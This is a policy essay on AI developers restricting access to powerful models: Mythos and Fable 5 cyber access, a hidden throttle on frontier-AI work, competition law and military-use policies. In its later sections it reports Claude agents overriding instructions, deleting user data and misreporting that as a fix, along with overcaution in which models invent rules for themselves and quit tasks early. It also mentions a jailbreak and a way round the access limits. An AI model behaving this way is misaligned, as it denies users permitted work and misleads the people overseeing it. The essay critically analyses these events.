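The $100 million in credits cost Anthropic less than $100 million, because the company counts them at its own prices and they introduce organisations to a product they may later pay for. Even at full price, they equal less than 1% of Anthropic's $11.6 billion in sales in the second quarter of 2026. The cash donations totalled $4 million.

Anthropic also sells its own security product, Claude Security, which scans a customer's code for flaws and suggests repairs. It originally used models that anyone could buy. CyberScoop reports that customers patched more than 2,100 flaws with it in three weeks. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that in August, Anthropic gave more defenders the cyber capabilities of Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, through updates to Claude Security and through security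 partners' products. Anthropic also set up a $35 million fund, again in credits, for open-source developers who fix flaws.

This makes Anthropic a supplier to security firms and a competitor of some of them, at least in code scanning. ANI's *Google, Nvidia, Microsoft among seven firms committing USD 26 billion to Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic's November presentation to investors listed cybersecurity among the areas where AI could take on more complex work.

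OpenAI is in a similar position. In May it launched Daybreak, which uses its Codex Security tool and GPT-5.5 model to build protections into software, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*. Both companies therefore decide which security firms get their most capable tools while selling security tools themselves.

### Findings that partners couldn't share

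At first, Glasswing members reported their findings to Anthropic and kept them inside the programme, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*. Anthropic had promised to publish the lessons within 90 days. In the meantime, a partner that found a flaw in widely used software might not have been free to warn another company that used it.

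Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive to object. His office's press release, *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (2026), includes the letter. He argued that a large hospital or utility with access to Mythos should be able to warn smaller ones that run similar software, because many of them would never get access or couldn't afford to use it. He accepted that some vetting was necessary, and he asked OpenAI to give members of its programme the same freedom to warn others.

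Anthropic changed the terms in May. Partners may now share their findings with other companies' security teams, industry bodies, regulators, open-source maintainers, journalists and the public, as long as they follow the usual responsible disclosure rules, which typically give the affected company 90 days to fix a flaw before the finder publishes it. Gottheimer's office credited his letter for the change, but teiss' *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* reports that Anthropic had begun telling partners about the new terms a week before the news came out, so the change may already have been under way when he wrote.

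Gottheimer had complained about a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic replied that there was "never a specific Glasswing NDA" and that partners had asked for the confidentiality clauses in their contracts. Both accounts can be true, since a clause in a larger contract can restrict disclosure as much as a separate agreement can. Partners had a good reason to ask, because a company doesn't want others to discuss a flaw in its product before the flaw is fixed.

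That reason justifies a narrower clause than the original. Anthropic could have let partners keep their own flaws confidential while leaving them free to warn others about flaws in shared software. It took about six weeks to adopt such terms. The new terms still leave sharing to each partner's discretion, so a company that finds a flaw affecting its competitors can legally choose not to warn them.

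### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

Anthropic mostly chose the first Glasswing members itself, although maintainers of open-source software could apply through another scheme. OpenAI lets organisations and individuals apply for access through *Trusted Access for Cyber*, and may ask applicants about their identity, their cybersecurity skills and the defensive work they want to do.

In spring 2026, OpenAI offered three levels of access. Anyone could use GPT-5.5 with the standard safeguards. Verified defenders got the same model with safeguards that interfered less with work such as studying malware or checking that a fix works. A smaller group could preview GPT-5.5-Cyber, which was the most permissive and came with stronger checks on the user. According to IT Brief New Zealand, individuals had to turn on stricter account security to use the most permissive models, while organisations could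 instead attest that their staff used phishing-resistant logins.

OpenAI's members may work only on systems that they own or have permission to test. They may not resell their access or build it into anything their customers use, so a security consultant can use the model inside her own firm but not in a product for her clients. In April, Glasswing had no place for an independent researcher who didn't maintain important software, whereas OpenAI would consider one.

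The two companies were taking different risks, though. OpenAI was loosening the safeguards on a model the public already had, while Anthropic was giving users access to an unreleased model that Britain's AI Security Institute judged to be a step up from other leading models in cyber capability. It was reasonable for Anthropic to start with fewer users, but that doesn't explain why it should have chosen those particular users.

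### Lobbying, and an order from Washington

Organisations spent the two months after the launch lobbying Anthropic for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*. Lobbying favours companies that already have a contact at Anthropic, usually its large customers and partners. A small water company with an equally strong case might not know whom to contact. But Anthropic's June expansion added water and power companies, so access didn't go only to the best-connected applicants.

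Anthropic wasn't completely free to decide who got access either. Just Security reports that the Trump administration resisted a plan to add another 70 organisations. The government may therefore have delayed some of those who waited through April and May.

The US order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June applied to every foreign national, inside or outside the country. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that Anthropic shut off both models for all customers to be sure of complying. But some early Glasswing members kept the older Mythos Preview, including Cisco and the industrial-security firm Dragos, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. ENISA, which had only just received its invitation, learned that it would get no access. Parts of the US National Security Agency lost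 Mythos 5, according to GovCon Wire.

The Next Web objects that Anthropic was deciding case by case who kept a powerful security tool, without explaining how. The objection to the secrecy is fair, but the pattern of access doesn't look like commercial favouritism. As The Next Web points out, American security firms kept access and a European agency didn't have it, which is roughly what an order about foreign nationals would produce. The order also covered Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by name, so Anthropic may have left the older model available to those who already had it.

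### Is "too dangerous to release" marketing?

ITPro notes that some people see Anthropic's caution as at least partly a marketing move. Scarcity certainly created demand, and companies lobbied for access to the model. Axios describes selective access as the best of both worlds for developers, since it keeps hacking tools away from criminals and earns money.

Other people could check whether Anthropic was exaggerating the danger. Anthropic reported the OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux flaws to the software's maintainers, who fixed them. For many flaws that hadn't yet been fixed, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the full description of the flaw. Once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recalculate the hash, and a match proves that Anthropic had that exact description in April. Until then, the hash reveals nothing that attackers could use.

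Anthropic also used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model rated 6,202 possible flaws as high or critical. CyberScoop reports that independent reviewers examined 1,752 of these (about 28%) and confirmed over 90% of that sample as real. The rate for the rest could be lower if the reviewers started with the most convincing ones. Still, biologists have seen no comparable evidence for the danger Anthropic cites in their field, so the company does much better on the evidence test in cybersecurity.

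All this shows that Mythos finds real flaws, but whether it was too dangerous to release also depends on how well safeguards could stop attackers from using it. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for a general release. Yet on the same day it promised Mythos-class models to all customers within weeks, according to 9to5Mac's *Anthropic expands Glasswing as it promises public Claude Mythos-class model releases*. Anthropic released Fable 5, a Mythos-class model, on 9 June.

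A sceptic could conclude that Anthropic judged the model too dangerous to release only until it wanted to sell it. The company had announced its plans for a share sale on 1 June, which makes the timing look worse. The innocent explanation is that Anthropic used a crude filter, as it had in biology, because it didn't yet have a precise one. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and that the filter would also catch some legitimate security work.

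Not everyone thought the crude filter was strong enough. On 12 June, Amazon told senior White House officials about a jailbreak, a way of getting around Fable 5's safeguards, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026). The government's order followed the same day. If the episode counts against Anthropic, it suggests the company released the model too early rather than exaggerated the danger. It also shows that a partner with about $18 billion invested in a developer can still report a problem that hurts the developer's business.

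The cost test gives a mixed result. Anthropic held Mythos, its best model, back from the public for nine weeks, giving up sales in a fast-moving market. But a developer that is short of chips loses less by limiting an expensive model, and Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic told investors its chipmaker had at times been unable to meet demand. We can't tell how much Anthropic could have sold in those nine weeks.

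The defensive case for a limited release is strong, as long as the limits are temporary. A flaw remains dangerous until someone writes a fix and users install it, so defenders need time, and Anthropic says that checking and fixing flaws now takes longer than finding them. Giving everyone the model at once would have helped attackers immediately, before defenders had the fixes they needed.

The head start is short, however. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within six to twelve months. The Stimson Center cites an estimate that open models, which anyone can download, trail the leading ones by six to nine months. It concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, but argues that governments should spend more on repairing and strengthening systems and less on deciding who may use a model. Just Security also reports that at least one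 group got around the restriction and accessed Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors.

### The access rules in December 2026

In October, Anthropic replaced its invitation list with applications for the three access tiers described in the first section. The *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lets individual researchers apply for the lowest tier with a photo ID, and the company aims to answer within two days. Small firms that test their clients' security can apply for the middle tier if they have been in business for a year, employ two certified testers and can show recent work. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

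These rules do better on the narrowness test than Glasswing did. Access depends on who someone is and what work they do, so a two-person testing firm can qualify without maintaining software for 100 million people. Anthropic was already planning a verification scheme in April, and starting it earlier would have given more defenders access during the months when few attackers had comparable tools.

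The scope of the rules doesn't closely follow Anthropic's commercial interests. In the October version, Anthropic explains that it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because those customers may reuse the capabilities for other purposes. They often have large budgets, so this caution probably costs Anthropic money.

The exemption test turns up two problems. Glasswing members moved to the top tier without a new approval for current models. Anyone else who wants that tier must go through the joint review with the US government and show that they have permission to test critical systems. Anthropic tells most operators of critical infrastructure that the lowest tier suits them. A company admitted in April, whether on merit or because Anthropic knew it well, may therefore keep access that it couldn't get today. Anthropic's months of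 experience with these members are a fair reason to let them continue during a review, but not to skip it.

The other problem concerns products. A security firm with approved access may use Claude to protect itself, but it needs separate permission to use it to serve customers. In early October, Anthropic accepted applications only for services in which the firm's own staff run the model and give customers the finished work. A firm that wanted to sell a code scanner could only register interest, even if its customers could not prompt the model. Anthropic's own scanner, Claude Security, and some partners' products had offered Mythos 5's capabilities since August.

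Being careful with products makes sense for safety, because a badly designed one would let unvetted strangers use a restricted model. But that reason applies equally to Anthropic's scanner and a rival's scanner that is just as locked down. By December, Anthropic had begun accepting such products in the lowest tier if the vendor lets it retain data, and it aims to decide on applications in about a week. It still doesn't take applications for products whose customers can prompt the model directly. OpenAI's published rules for Trusted Access were stricter, because they barred members from building any customer product on it.

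Even after approving a firm, Anthropic can narrow or withdraw its access at Anthropic's "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. A firm that builds a scanner on Mythos relies on a competitor to judge its conduct, with no outside body to hear an appeal. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent organisation might eventually be the best home for large security projects like Glasswing. A good first job for that organisation would be deciding who may build on the model and who loses that right.

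## When does a safety restriction also block a competitor?

A security firm that builds a scanner on Claude competes with one of Anthropic's smaller products, while a company that uses Claude to help build its own AI model competes with Anthropic's main product. Anthropic also restricts the latter use, and for about two days in June 2026 it did so without telling the affected users.

### Fable 5's hidden limit

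When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, it described the model's safeguards in the system card, the developer's report on its tests of a new model. Most of them, like the biology fallback, notified the user. But Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that page 13 of the 319-page card described a safeguard users would not see. If someone wanted help building a frontier language model (one of the most capable of its time), Fable 5 would still do the task, but deliberately less well.

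The original wording, which Willison preserved and Anthropic has since replaced, gave three examples of restricted work: preparing the first and largest stage of a model's training, spreading that training over many machines, and designing AI chips. Anthropic expected the limit to affect fewer than 0.1% of organisations, according to *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026). The company had said in September 2025 that it had more than 300,000 business customers, so 0.1% would be about 300. Probably no more than a few dozen companies train frontier models, so the estimate could also include many start-ups and university groups.

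Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives two reasons for the restriction. The company feared speeding up other developers that might build equally dangerous systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", though it said it was uncertain how severe this risk was. It also noted that its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models. A technical barrier would stop people who were willing to ignore the terms.

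Anthropic had already raised the concern behind the first reason for the launch in a February risk report, so it didn't invent that reason. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, Anthropic published an essay on 4 June about how AI was doing a growing share of its own research and speeding up its progress, and called for an option to slow AI development.

Critics objected within hours. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the secret limit "shockingly hostile". The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* reports that Will Brown of the start-up Prime Intellect said it felt as if Anthropic trusted nobody else to do AI research. On 10 June Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the limit visible. Its own apps now sent flagged requests to a weaker Claude model and told the user. Developers who connected their own software to Fable 5 got a refusal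 with a reason, unless they had set up a switch to another model.

Anthropic deliberated before keeping the limit secret. According to the revised card, it had tested prototypes of the hidden limit, some of which made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly. It had also interviewed Mythos 5 about the plan, and the model raised concerns. One heading in the card calls the measures "competitive use safeguards", which fits awkwardly with Anthropic's defense of the restriction on safety grounds.

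### Secrecy and scope

The critics had two complaints: that Anthropic hid the restriction, and that it restricted this work at all.

A hidden limit harms more people than it targets. When an experiment fails, the researcher can't tell whether the idea or the model's help was bad. Even users the filter never affects can't be sure of that. Secrecy has a safety rationale, because people who see a block know to rephrase the question or switch to another model, as the platform in the chikungunya case did when Claude refused a request. But Anthropic accepted this weakness of visible blocks in its biology and cybersecurity safeguards, where it thought misuse could kill people, so it is hard to see why AI research needed a stricter method.

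The reversal addressed the complaint about secrecy but not the one about scope. Willison (2026) welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should drop the whole category of refusals. *The Batch*, a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, agreed in *Behold Mythos!*. It asked readers to imagine Microsoft forbidding developers to use Windows to build programs that compete with Microsoft's.

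Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card*. He thought Anthropic's motive might be partly competition and partly safety, and that it was legitimate either way, but that hiding the restriction was a serious mistake. The comparison with Windows is also imperfect, because asking Claude to design a training system is more like borrowing a company's engineers than using its operating system. Few companies lend their engineers to rivals, though a company that refuses doesn't usually say it is protecting the public.

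The restriction could also hinder people who check AI for safety. WIRED's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* raised this worry about outside evaluators, and Understanding AI reports similar fears for academic research. Safety researchers often train models themselves to study how bad behaviour develops, and some of that work resembles building a competing model. Under the hidden version of the restriction, an evaluator testing how well Fable 5 does AI research might have unknowingly scored a weakened version and reported that the model was less capable, and therefore less dangerous, than it was.

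When the restriction is visible, evaluators can at least see which results to discard, but they still can't do the blocked work. On its product page for the current model, *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic invites security teams and life scientists to apply for looser safeguards, but it mentions no such scheme for AI safety researchers.

### The sabotage complaints in November

By November, part of the restriction was built into the model itself. While training Fable 5.2, Anthropic limited gains in some skills that could speed up AI development, such as improving the design of language models. Help Net Security reports that this left the model roughly level with the cheaper Opus 5.5 in those areas. This kind of limit can't trigger a notice, because no request is blocked. Anthropic disclosed it at launch, so it isn't secret in the way the June limit was. But the product page recommends Fable 5.2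 for machine-learning research and lists safeguards only for cybersecurity and biology, so a customer who read only that page wouldn't learn about the limit.

In late November, developers began to complain that Claude was sabotaging their machine-learning work. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026), a partisan account, describes two cases. In one, an artist who makes image-generating models said a model built with Claude still produced broken pictures after 24,000 training steps, while one built with Google's Gemini 4 Neon produced clean ones after 4,000. He hadn't repeated the test, and one badly chosen setting can ruin a training run.

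The other complaint came from Jake Kozloski, head of the matchmaking service Keeper, who had asked Gemini to check whether Claude had sabotaged Keeper's code. The question was leading, and Gemini is made by one of Anthropic's competitors, so the logs he published afterwards are better evidence. According to Keeper, one of Claude's helper agents labelled ethnicity a "protected trait" and set it aside, and another did the same with skin tone, although Keeper's staff had said to keep every preference that didn't hurt accuracy. Claude's reviewing agent wrote that a human should decide. Another agent deleted the skin-tone preferences anyway, and Claude reported the change as a fix. About 6.5% of the members who had described the looks they wanted lost those preferences entirely.

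If the logs are complete, Claude overrode its instructions and misreported what it had done. This is a serious fault, but a matchmaking service doesn't compete with Anthropic, so the case is little evidence of a plot against rivals.

Edwin Arbus, who handles product and community communication at Anthropic, denied that the company had trained Claude to sabotage work. He blamed overcaution, saying that during a long task Claude may write extra rules for itself and keep following them after they stop being useful. Infobae reports that Anthropic had seen this in its internal work, and in Opus 5.5 as well as Fable 5. Opus 5.5 didn't have the latest training changes, so the same fault in that model is evidence against deliberate throttling, although outsiders have only Anthropic's word for it.

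In Anthropic's own tests, the new model, Mythos 5.2, also often stopped early. On open-ended research tasks, it quit without running an experiment in 63% of medium-difficulty sessions, according to *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей*. In repeated programming tests, it left feasible work unfinished in 6 to 13% of sessions, compared with 4% for Fable 5.1.

An outside laboratory could test the denial fairly cheaply by giving Fable 5.2 pairs of tasks that need the same programming, one for a frontier language model and the other for something like a weather forecast. Overcaution alone should affect both tasks about equally. A large gap between them would suggest that the purpose of the work mattered.

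The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms technical bugs after weeks of complaints* (2025) reports that when users complained about Claude's declining quality in 2025, Anthropic traced the problems to bugs and said that it never intentionally degraded the quality of its models. Nine months later, in June, it intentionally degraded some answers, which made the denial harder to believe. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Restricts Claude Fable 5 on Frontier AI Development Tasks* added to the confusion on 27 November by describing the hidden limit as if it still applied, more than five months after Anthropic had withdrawn it.

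### Contracts that forbid building a rival

Anthropic and several other developers bar customers from using their models to build rivals. OpenAI's terms forbid using its models' output to develop models that compete with OpenAI, and Google's developer terms forbid using the Gemini service to develop competing models. Meta's licence for its early Llama models, which anyone could download, banned using their output to improve other language models, but Meta dropped that ban in 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under a licence that expressly lets others train on its output.

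Anthropic's terms are broader than OpenAI's and Google's. mkotlikov's *Fable 5 Considered Harmful* points out that Anthropic's consumer terms forbid using Claude to build competing products of any kind, and its commercial terms have a similar clause. Anthropic now sells a programming tool, a code scanner and a workbench for scientists, so the ban, read literally, could cover many of its own customers. In practice, Anthropic has long sold Claude to companies whose programming tools compete with its own. But if a company rarely enforces a broad ban, it can choose which competitor to enforce it against.

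These bans apply to careful and reckless rivals alike. They are ordinary commercial terms, which software companies used long before chatbots existed, and a developer can defend them without a safety argument. Problems arise when a developer uses the same ban for both commercial and safety purposes.

#### Windsurf and OpenAI lose access

In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of the direct access to Claude that it sold to Windsurf, which makes a programming tool. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said he had received less than five days' notice and had wanted to pay for the full capacity. The press had reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf for roughly $3 billion. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said at a TechCrunch conference that it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also said Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to keep it for lasting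 partnerships.

The OpenAI deal collapsed in July, another start-up, Cognition, bought what remained of Windsurf, and Windsurf soon had Claude again. This fits Kaplan's first explanation better than his second, unless the shortage happened to ease that month. Anthropic never claimed that Windsurf was dangerous, and Kaplan was open about the commercial reason, so customers and critics could judge the restriction as a commercial decision.

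Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in late July 2025. WIRED reported on 1 August that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools to compare the two companies' models at coding, writing and handling dangerous requests. Anthropic called this a direct violation of its terms and said that OpenAI's technical staff had also used its coding tool before the launch of GPT-5. OpenAI replied that testing other companies' models is standard practice and improves safety, and that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's models.

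Anthropic promised to keep giving OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety tests. In late August the two companies published results from safety tests they had run on each other's models, so some access continued. But comparing models to see which is safer involves much the same work as comparing them to build a better one. If a developer can decide which purpose a rival's comparison serves, it has some control over who may publish unflattering results about its model.

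#### Accusations of copying

A company can also copy part of a model's ability by distillation, which means training another model on the first model's answers. Developers legitimately distill their own models to make small, cheap versions. A competitor that distills another company's model can save much of the cost of research.

OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. DeepSeek denied doing this deliberately. In material published with its Nature paper that September, it said it had trained the model underlying R1 on ordinary web pages and e-books. It said some of the pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so DeepSeek's model might have learned from them indirectly. This is plausible, since many such answers are on the web, but outsiders can't check it without the training data.

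In February 2026, Anthropic made a more detailed accusation in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. It said three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed about 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic had identified the companies from connection data and account details, which it didn't publish in full. The three companies did not immediately reply to reporters.

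The evidence is stronger against some companies than others. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for 150,000 exchanges, less than 1% of the total, and a company could produce that many just by testing a competitor's model thoroughly. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges are much harder to explain as testing. Anthropic also said that MiniMax moved almost half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

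Anthropic argues that a copied model can have Claude's abilities without its safeguards. This matters if the copied abilities are dangerous, but Anthropic would have wanted to stop the copying anyway. According to Help Net Security, Fable 5.2 uses methods that were earlier reported to cut the data copiers collected by 90 to 99%. mkotlikov objects that Anthropic built its own models from the open internet and now treats people who learn from its output as thieves. The charge of hypocrisy has some merit, but it doesn't affect whether copied models are dangerous.

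The June limit targeted the use of Claude as a research assistant, which is also different from copying its answers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said that Chinese developers might now find it nearly impossible to speed up their work with Anthropic's latest model, according to South China Morning Post's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 curbs create new hurdles*. Anthropic already refused to sell to Chinese developers, but the limit took away something that developers in California or Paris had been able to buy as paying customers.

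### Apple and the parental-control apps

Apple faced a similar accusation in 2019, and investigators later obtained internal emails. In September 2018, Apple added to the iPhone a tool called Screen Time, which lets parents limit their children's phone use. Over the following months, Apple removed or restricted at least 11 of the 17 most popular apps that did the same job, as Jack Nicas (2019) reported in The New York Times' *Apple Cracks Down on Apps That Fight iPhone Addiction*.

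Apple answered that this was a matter of security, not competition. Many of the apps relied on mobile device management, a technology that employers use to control their staff's phones. It can reveal a phone's location, installed apps and browsing history, and Apple said that only a parent should have this power over a child's phone. The danger was real, but Apple had built the technology and had known about it for years, and parents had long used some of these apps.

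*Investigation of Competition in Digital Markets* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House antitrust subcommittee, found that Apple's vice-president of marketing communications had called the newspaper report "quite incriminating" and asked whether it was true. Apple's communications team then asked the chief executive, Tim Cook, to approve a message saying the removals were about children's privacy. At a hearing, Representative Lucy McBath asked Cook why Apple had allowed a Saudi government app that used the same technology to stay. Cook pointed out that the App Store still had more than 30 parental-control apps.

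In June 2019, Apple began allowing parental-control apps to use the technology if their developers promised not to sell or share the data. This narrower rule dealt with much of the privacy problem and let the competitors return, and Apple could have tried it before removing any apps.

The emails don't prove that Apple removed the apps to help Screen Time, since a company with a sound reason would also ask its press office to explain it. The Saudi app and the later rule are stronger evidence because they concern what Apple did. Like Apple, Anthropic kept for itself what it denied to others when it set its June limit. But Fable 5 was new, so Anthropic wasn't suddenly finding a danger in something it had allowed for years.

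### Can one rule serve safety and market share?

Suppose a developer is more careful than its rivals and has a six-month lead. It can use part of the lead for safety, for example by delaying a release to fix a problem. If its own model helps the rivals catch up, it loses that time. A restriction that slows the rivals then protects the public, but the developer can't get that benefit without also protecting its market share. The pause Anthropic announced on 30 November gives this argument some support, because Anthropic gave up part of a lead.

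The argument depends on the developer really being more careful, and every developer is likely to believe it is. It also depends on the restriction slowing rivals. *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export controls* reports that Anthropic's employees informally estimated that Mythos had sped up their research about fourfold, while the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated 1.55 times. A year's work would take three months at the first rate and just under eight at the second. But a blocked rival could still use Opus 4.8 or another company's model, so it would lose only the difference between that model and Fable 5, which may be small.

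Anthropic's evidence of danger is also weaker here than it was in cybersecurity. The same system card concludes that the company's threat model for automated research, in which AI dramatically accelerates fields such as AI itself, did not apply to Mythos 5. Anthropic found that AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its AI progress, and it judged the model far from able to replace its senior researchers. These findings don't contradict the restriction, because a speed-up of 1.55 times falls short of doubling and could still help a reckless competitor. But Anthropic treated the model's research ability as dangerous when others used it, even though it treated the same ability as modest when assessing its own use.

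Anthropic does poorly on the exemption test here. According to Goldman, Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic let itself, the leading laboratory, use its best model for frontier research while hampering everyone else. If faster progress is the danger, the leader's progress matters most. Anthropic could answer that it has better safeguards than the others, but nobody outside the company had checked this before the rule took effect. The limit built into Fable 5.2 may do better. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model, so staff who use it have the same limit, unless Anthropic keeps an unrestricted version for itself.

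The June rule's scope matched the market more closely than the hazard. A rule aimed at reckless developers would have exempted those with good safeguards, as the biology and cybersecurity programmes are meant to do. The June rule applied equally to a university group, a cautious competitor and a careless one. It was still narrower than the contract, because it covered only frontier development and so did not affect most competing products. The narrowness test also counts against the secrecy, because Anthropic had a visible alternative ready on launch day and adopted it within two days.

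Anthropic gave up very little revenue for the restriction, and the burden fell mostly on rivals. The timing is harder to interpret, because the company had filed for its share sale on 1 June, but the launch of a more capable model is also a natural time to add a safeguard. Ball warned that the episode greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety "has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior". That conclusion is too strong to draw from one case, because Anthropic's fear of faster progress was on record before the launch. Still, the restriction helped Anthropic commercially more than the company's evidence of danger could justify.

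### What competition law requires

A company in the United States can usually refuse to sell to a competitor, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004). The main exceptions concern companies with monopoly power, such as one that ends a profitable arrangement with a rival to drive it out of the market. Anthropic would be hard to sue successfully under these exceptions, because its own product page shows Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beating Fable 5.2 on a test of business workflows, and a developer that loses access to Claude can buy from Google or OpenAI.

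If a developer did have monopoly power and a plaintiff showed that its restriction harmed competition, an American court would ask the developer to justify the restriction. The appeals court in *United States v. Microsoft* (2001) said that the justification must not be a pretext, and that the plaintiff may then argue that the harm to competition outweighs the benefit. Safety can be a valid justification. In *Epic Games v. Apple* (2023), another appeals court accepted security and privacy as legitimate reasons for Apple's control over iPhone apps, because they help Apple compete for customers who value them.

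That reasoning fits Anthropic's case less well, because Apple claimed to protect its phone customers, while Anthropic claimed to protect the public from what its customers might build. American courts have been sceptical of the idea that competition itself is dangerous. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence and left Congress to decide whether an industry needs less competition. That case concerned an agreement among competitors, which courts treat more strictly than one company's decision. AI developers that jointly refused to serve a rival would therefore run a much greater legal risk than Anthropic did alone.

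European law is stricter with dominant companies. Hilti, which made nail guns, tried to keep other companies' nails out of them and argued that those nails were unsafe. In 1991 a European court answered that removing products it considers dangerous is a job for public authorities, not for a dominant company acting on its own initiative. In a 2025 case about Google's Android Auto, the EU's highest court held that a company with a dominant platform may refuse to make it work with another company's app if the connection would compromise the platform's security. If the only obstacle is that the necessary software doesn't exist yet, the company must normally build it within a reasonable time and may charge for it. A dominant AI developer might likewise have to show that it couldn't tell careful customers from reckless ones, or start building a way to do so.

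Secrecy raises a different legal question that doesn't depend on market power. The US Federal Trade Commission treats a practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. Charging full price for deliberately weakened answers comes close to meeting that definition. Anthropic could reply that it had disclosed the policy, but the disclosure was on page 13 of a system card, and a regulator might doubt that reasonable customers would read it before asking for help with their code.

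## What happens when a large customer or a rival's release pushes restrictions down?

A restriction that drives away a large customer costs the developer money, which gives the developer a reason to relax it. Between January 2024 and February 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all loosened their rules on military or intelligence work. By the end of July 2025, each had a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million.

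### Three companies change their military rules

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned activity with a "high risk of physical harm" and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The new version barred users from harming themselves or others and still gave developing or using weapons as an example, but it no longer mentioned the military. OpenAI didn't announce the change. The Intercept revealed it two days later in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024).

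OpenAI said it wanted rules that were clearer and easier to remember. But it declined to say whether the new ban on harm covered all military use, so the rules became less clear on that point. It later gave a better reason, that it wanted to do some national security work. A spokesperson told Verdict that OpenAI was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software, and that the old policy might not have allowed this. An exception for defensive cybersecurity would have allowed that work without removing the whole ban on military use.

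OpenAI's defence work then grew. In December 2024 it agreed to help the weapons maker Anduril improve systems that defend against drones, and in June 2025 it won its Pentagon contract, which covered tools for combat as well as office work. There is no public evidence that OpenAI had either deal in mind when it changed the policy. But a spokesperson had said in January 2024 that the military still couldn't use OpenAI's technology to destroy property. That is hard to reconcile with a system for bringing down drones, even if few people would object to stopping a drone about to hit soldiers.

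Anthropic made its first announced exceptions to its misuse restrictions in mid-2024. *Expanding access to Claude for government* announced that US intelligence agencies could get two Claude models through Amazon, and that selected agencies could use them for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis. Anthropic kept its bans on weapons, censorship, disinformation and malicious cyber operations. It said that governments have unique needs and legal powers, and that early warning of military activity could give diplomats time to prevent a conflict.

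In November 2024, Anthropic, Amazon and Palantir announced that they would offer Claude to US intelligence and defence agencies on Palantir's platform. Palantir sells data-analysis software to armed forces and intelligence agencies. The companies didn't publish a price. They said Claude would help officials analyse large amounts of complex data quickly.

By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for companies that supplied Claude to the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection as well as intelligence analysis, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Yet in *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026), a public page dated 16 March, Anthropic still gave foreign intelligence analysis as its only example and said the ban on malicious cyber operations remained. Anthropic could argue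 that a lawful military operation isn't malicious, but readers couldn't have learned from that page what the company had allowed the Pentagon to do.

Anthropic also couldn't check whether the Pentagon kept to the remaining limits. The court found that these limits were purely contractual and that Anthropic couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts. By contrast, Anthropic could read what the virologists in its misuse report had typed.

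Google had the strictest published pledge of the three. In 2018, thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. Google didn't renew the contract, and it published its *AI Principles*, which listed applications it would not pursue. These included weapons, other technologies mainly meant to injure people, and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms".

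Google removed the list on 4 February 2025 and promised instead to assess whether the benefits of specific work "substantially outweigh potential risks" and to respect widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Google explained in *Responsible AI* that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that there was a global competition to lead in it, and that companies and democratic governments should work together to support national security. The company declined to answer Tiku and De Vynck's specific questions about weapons and surveillance for their article *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025).

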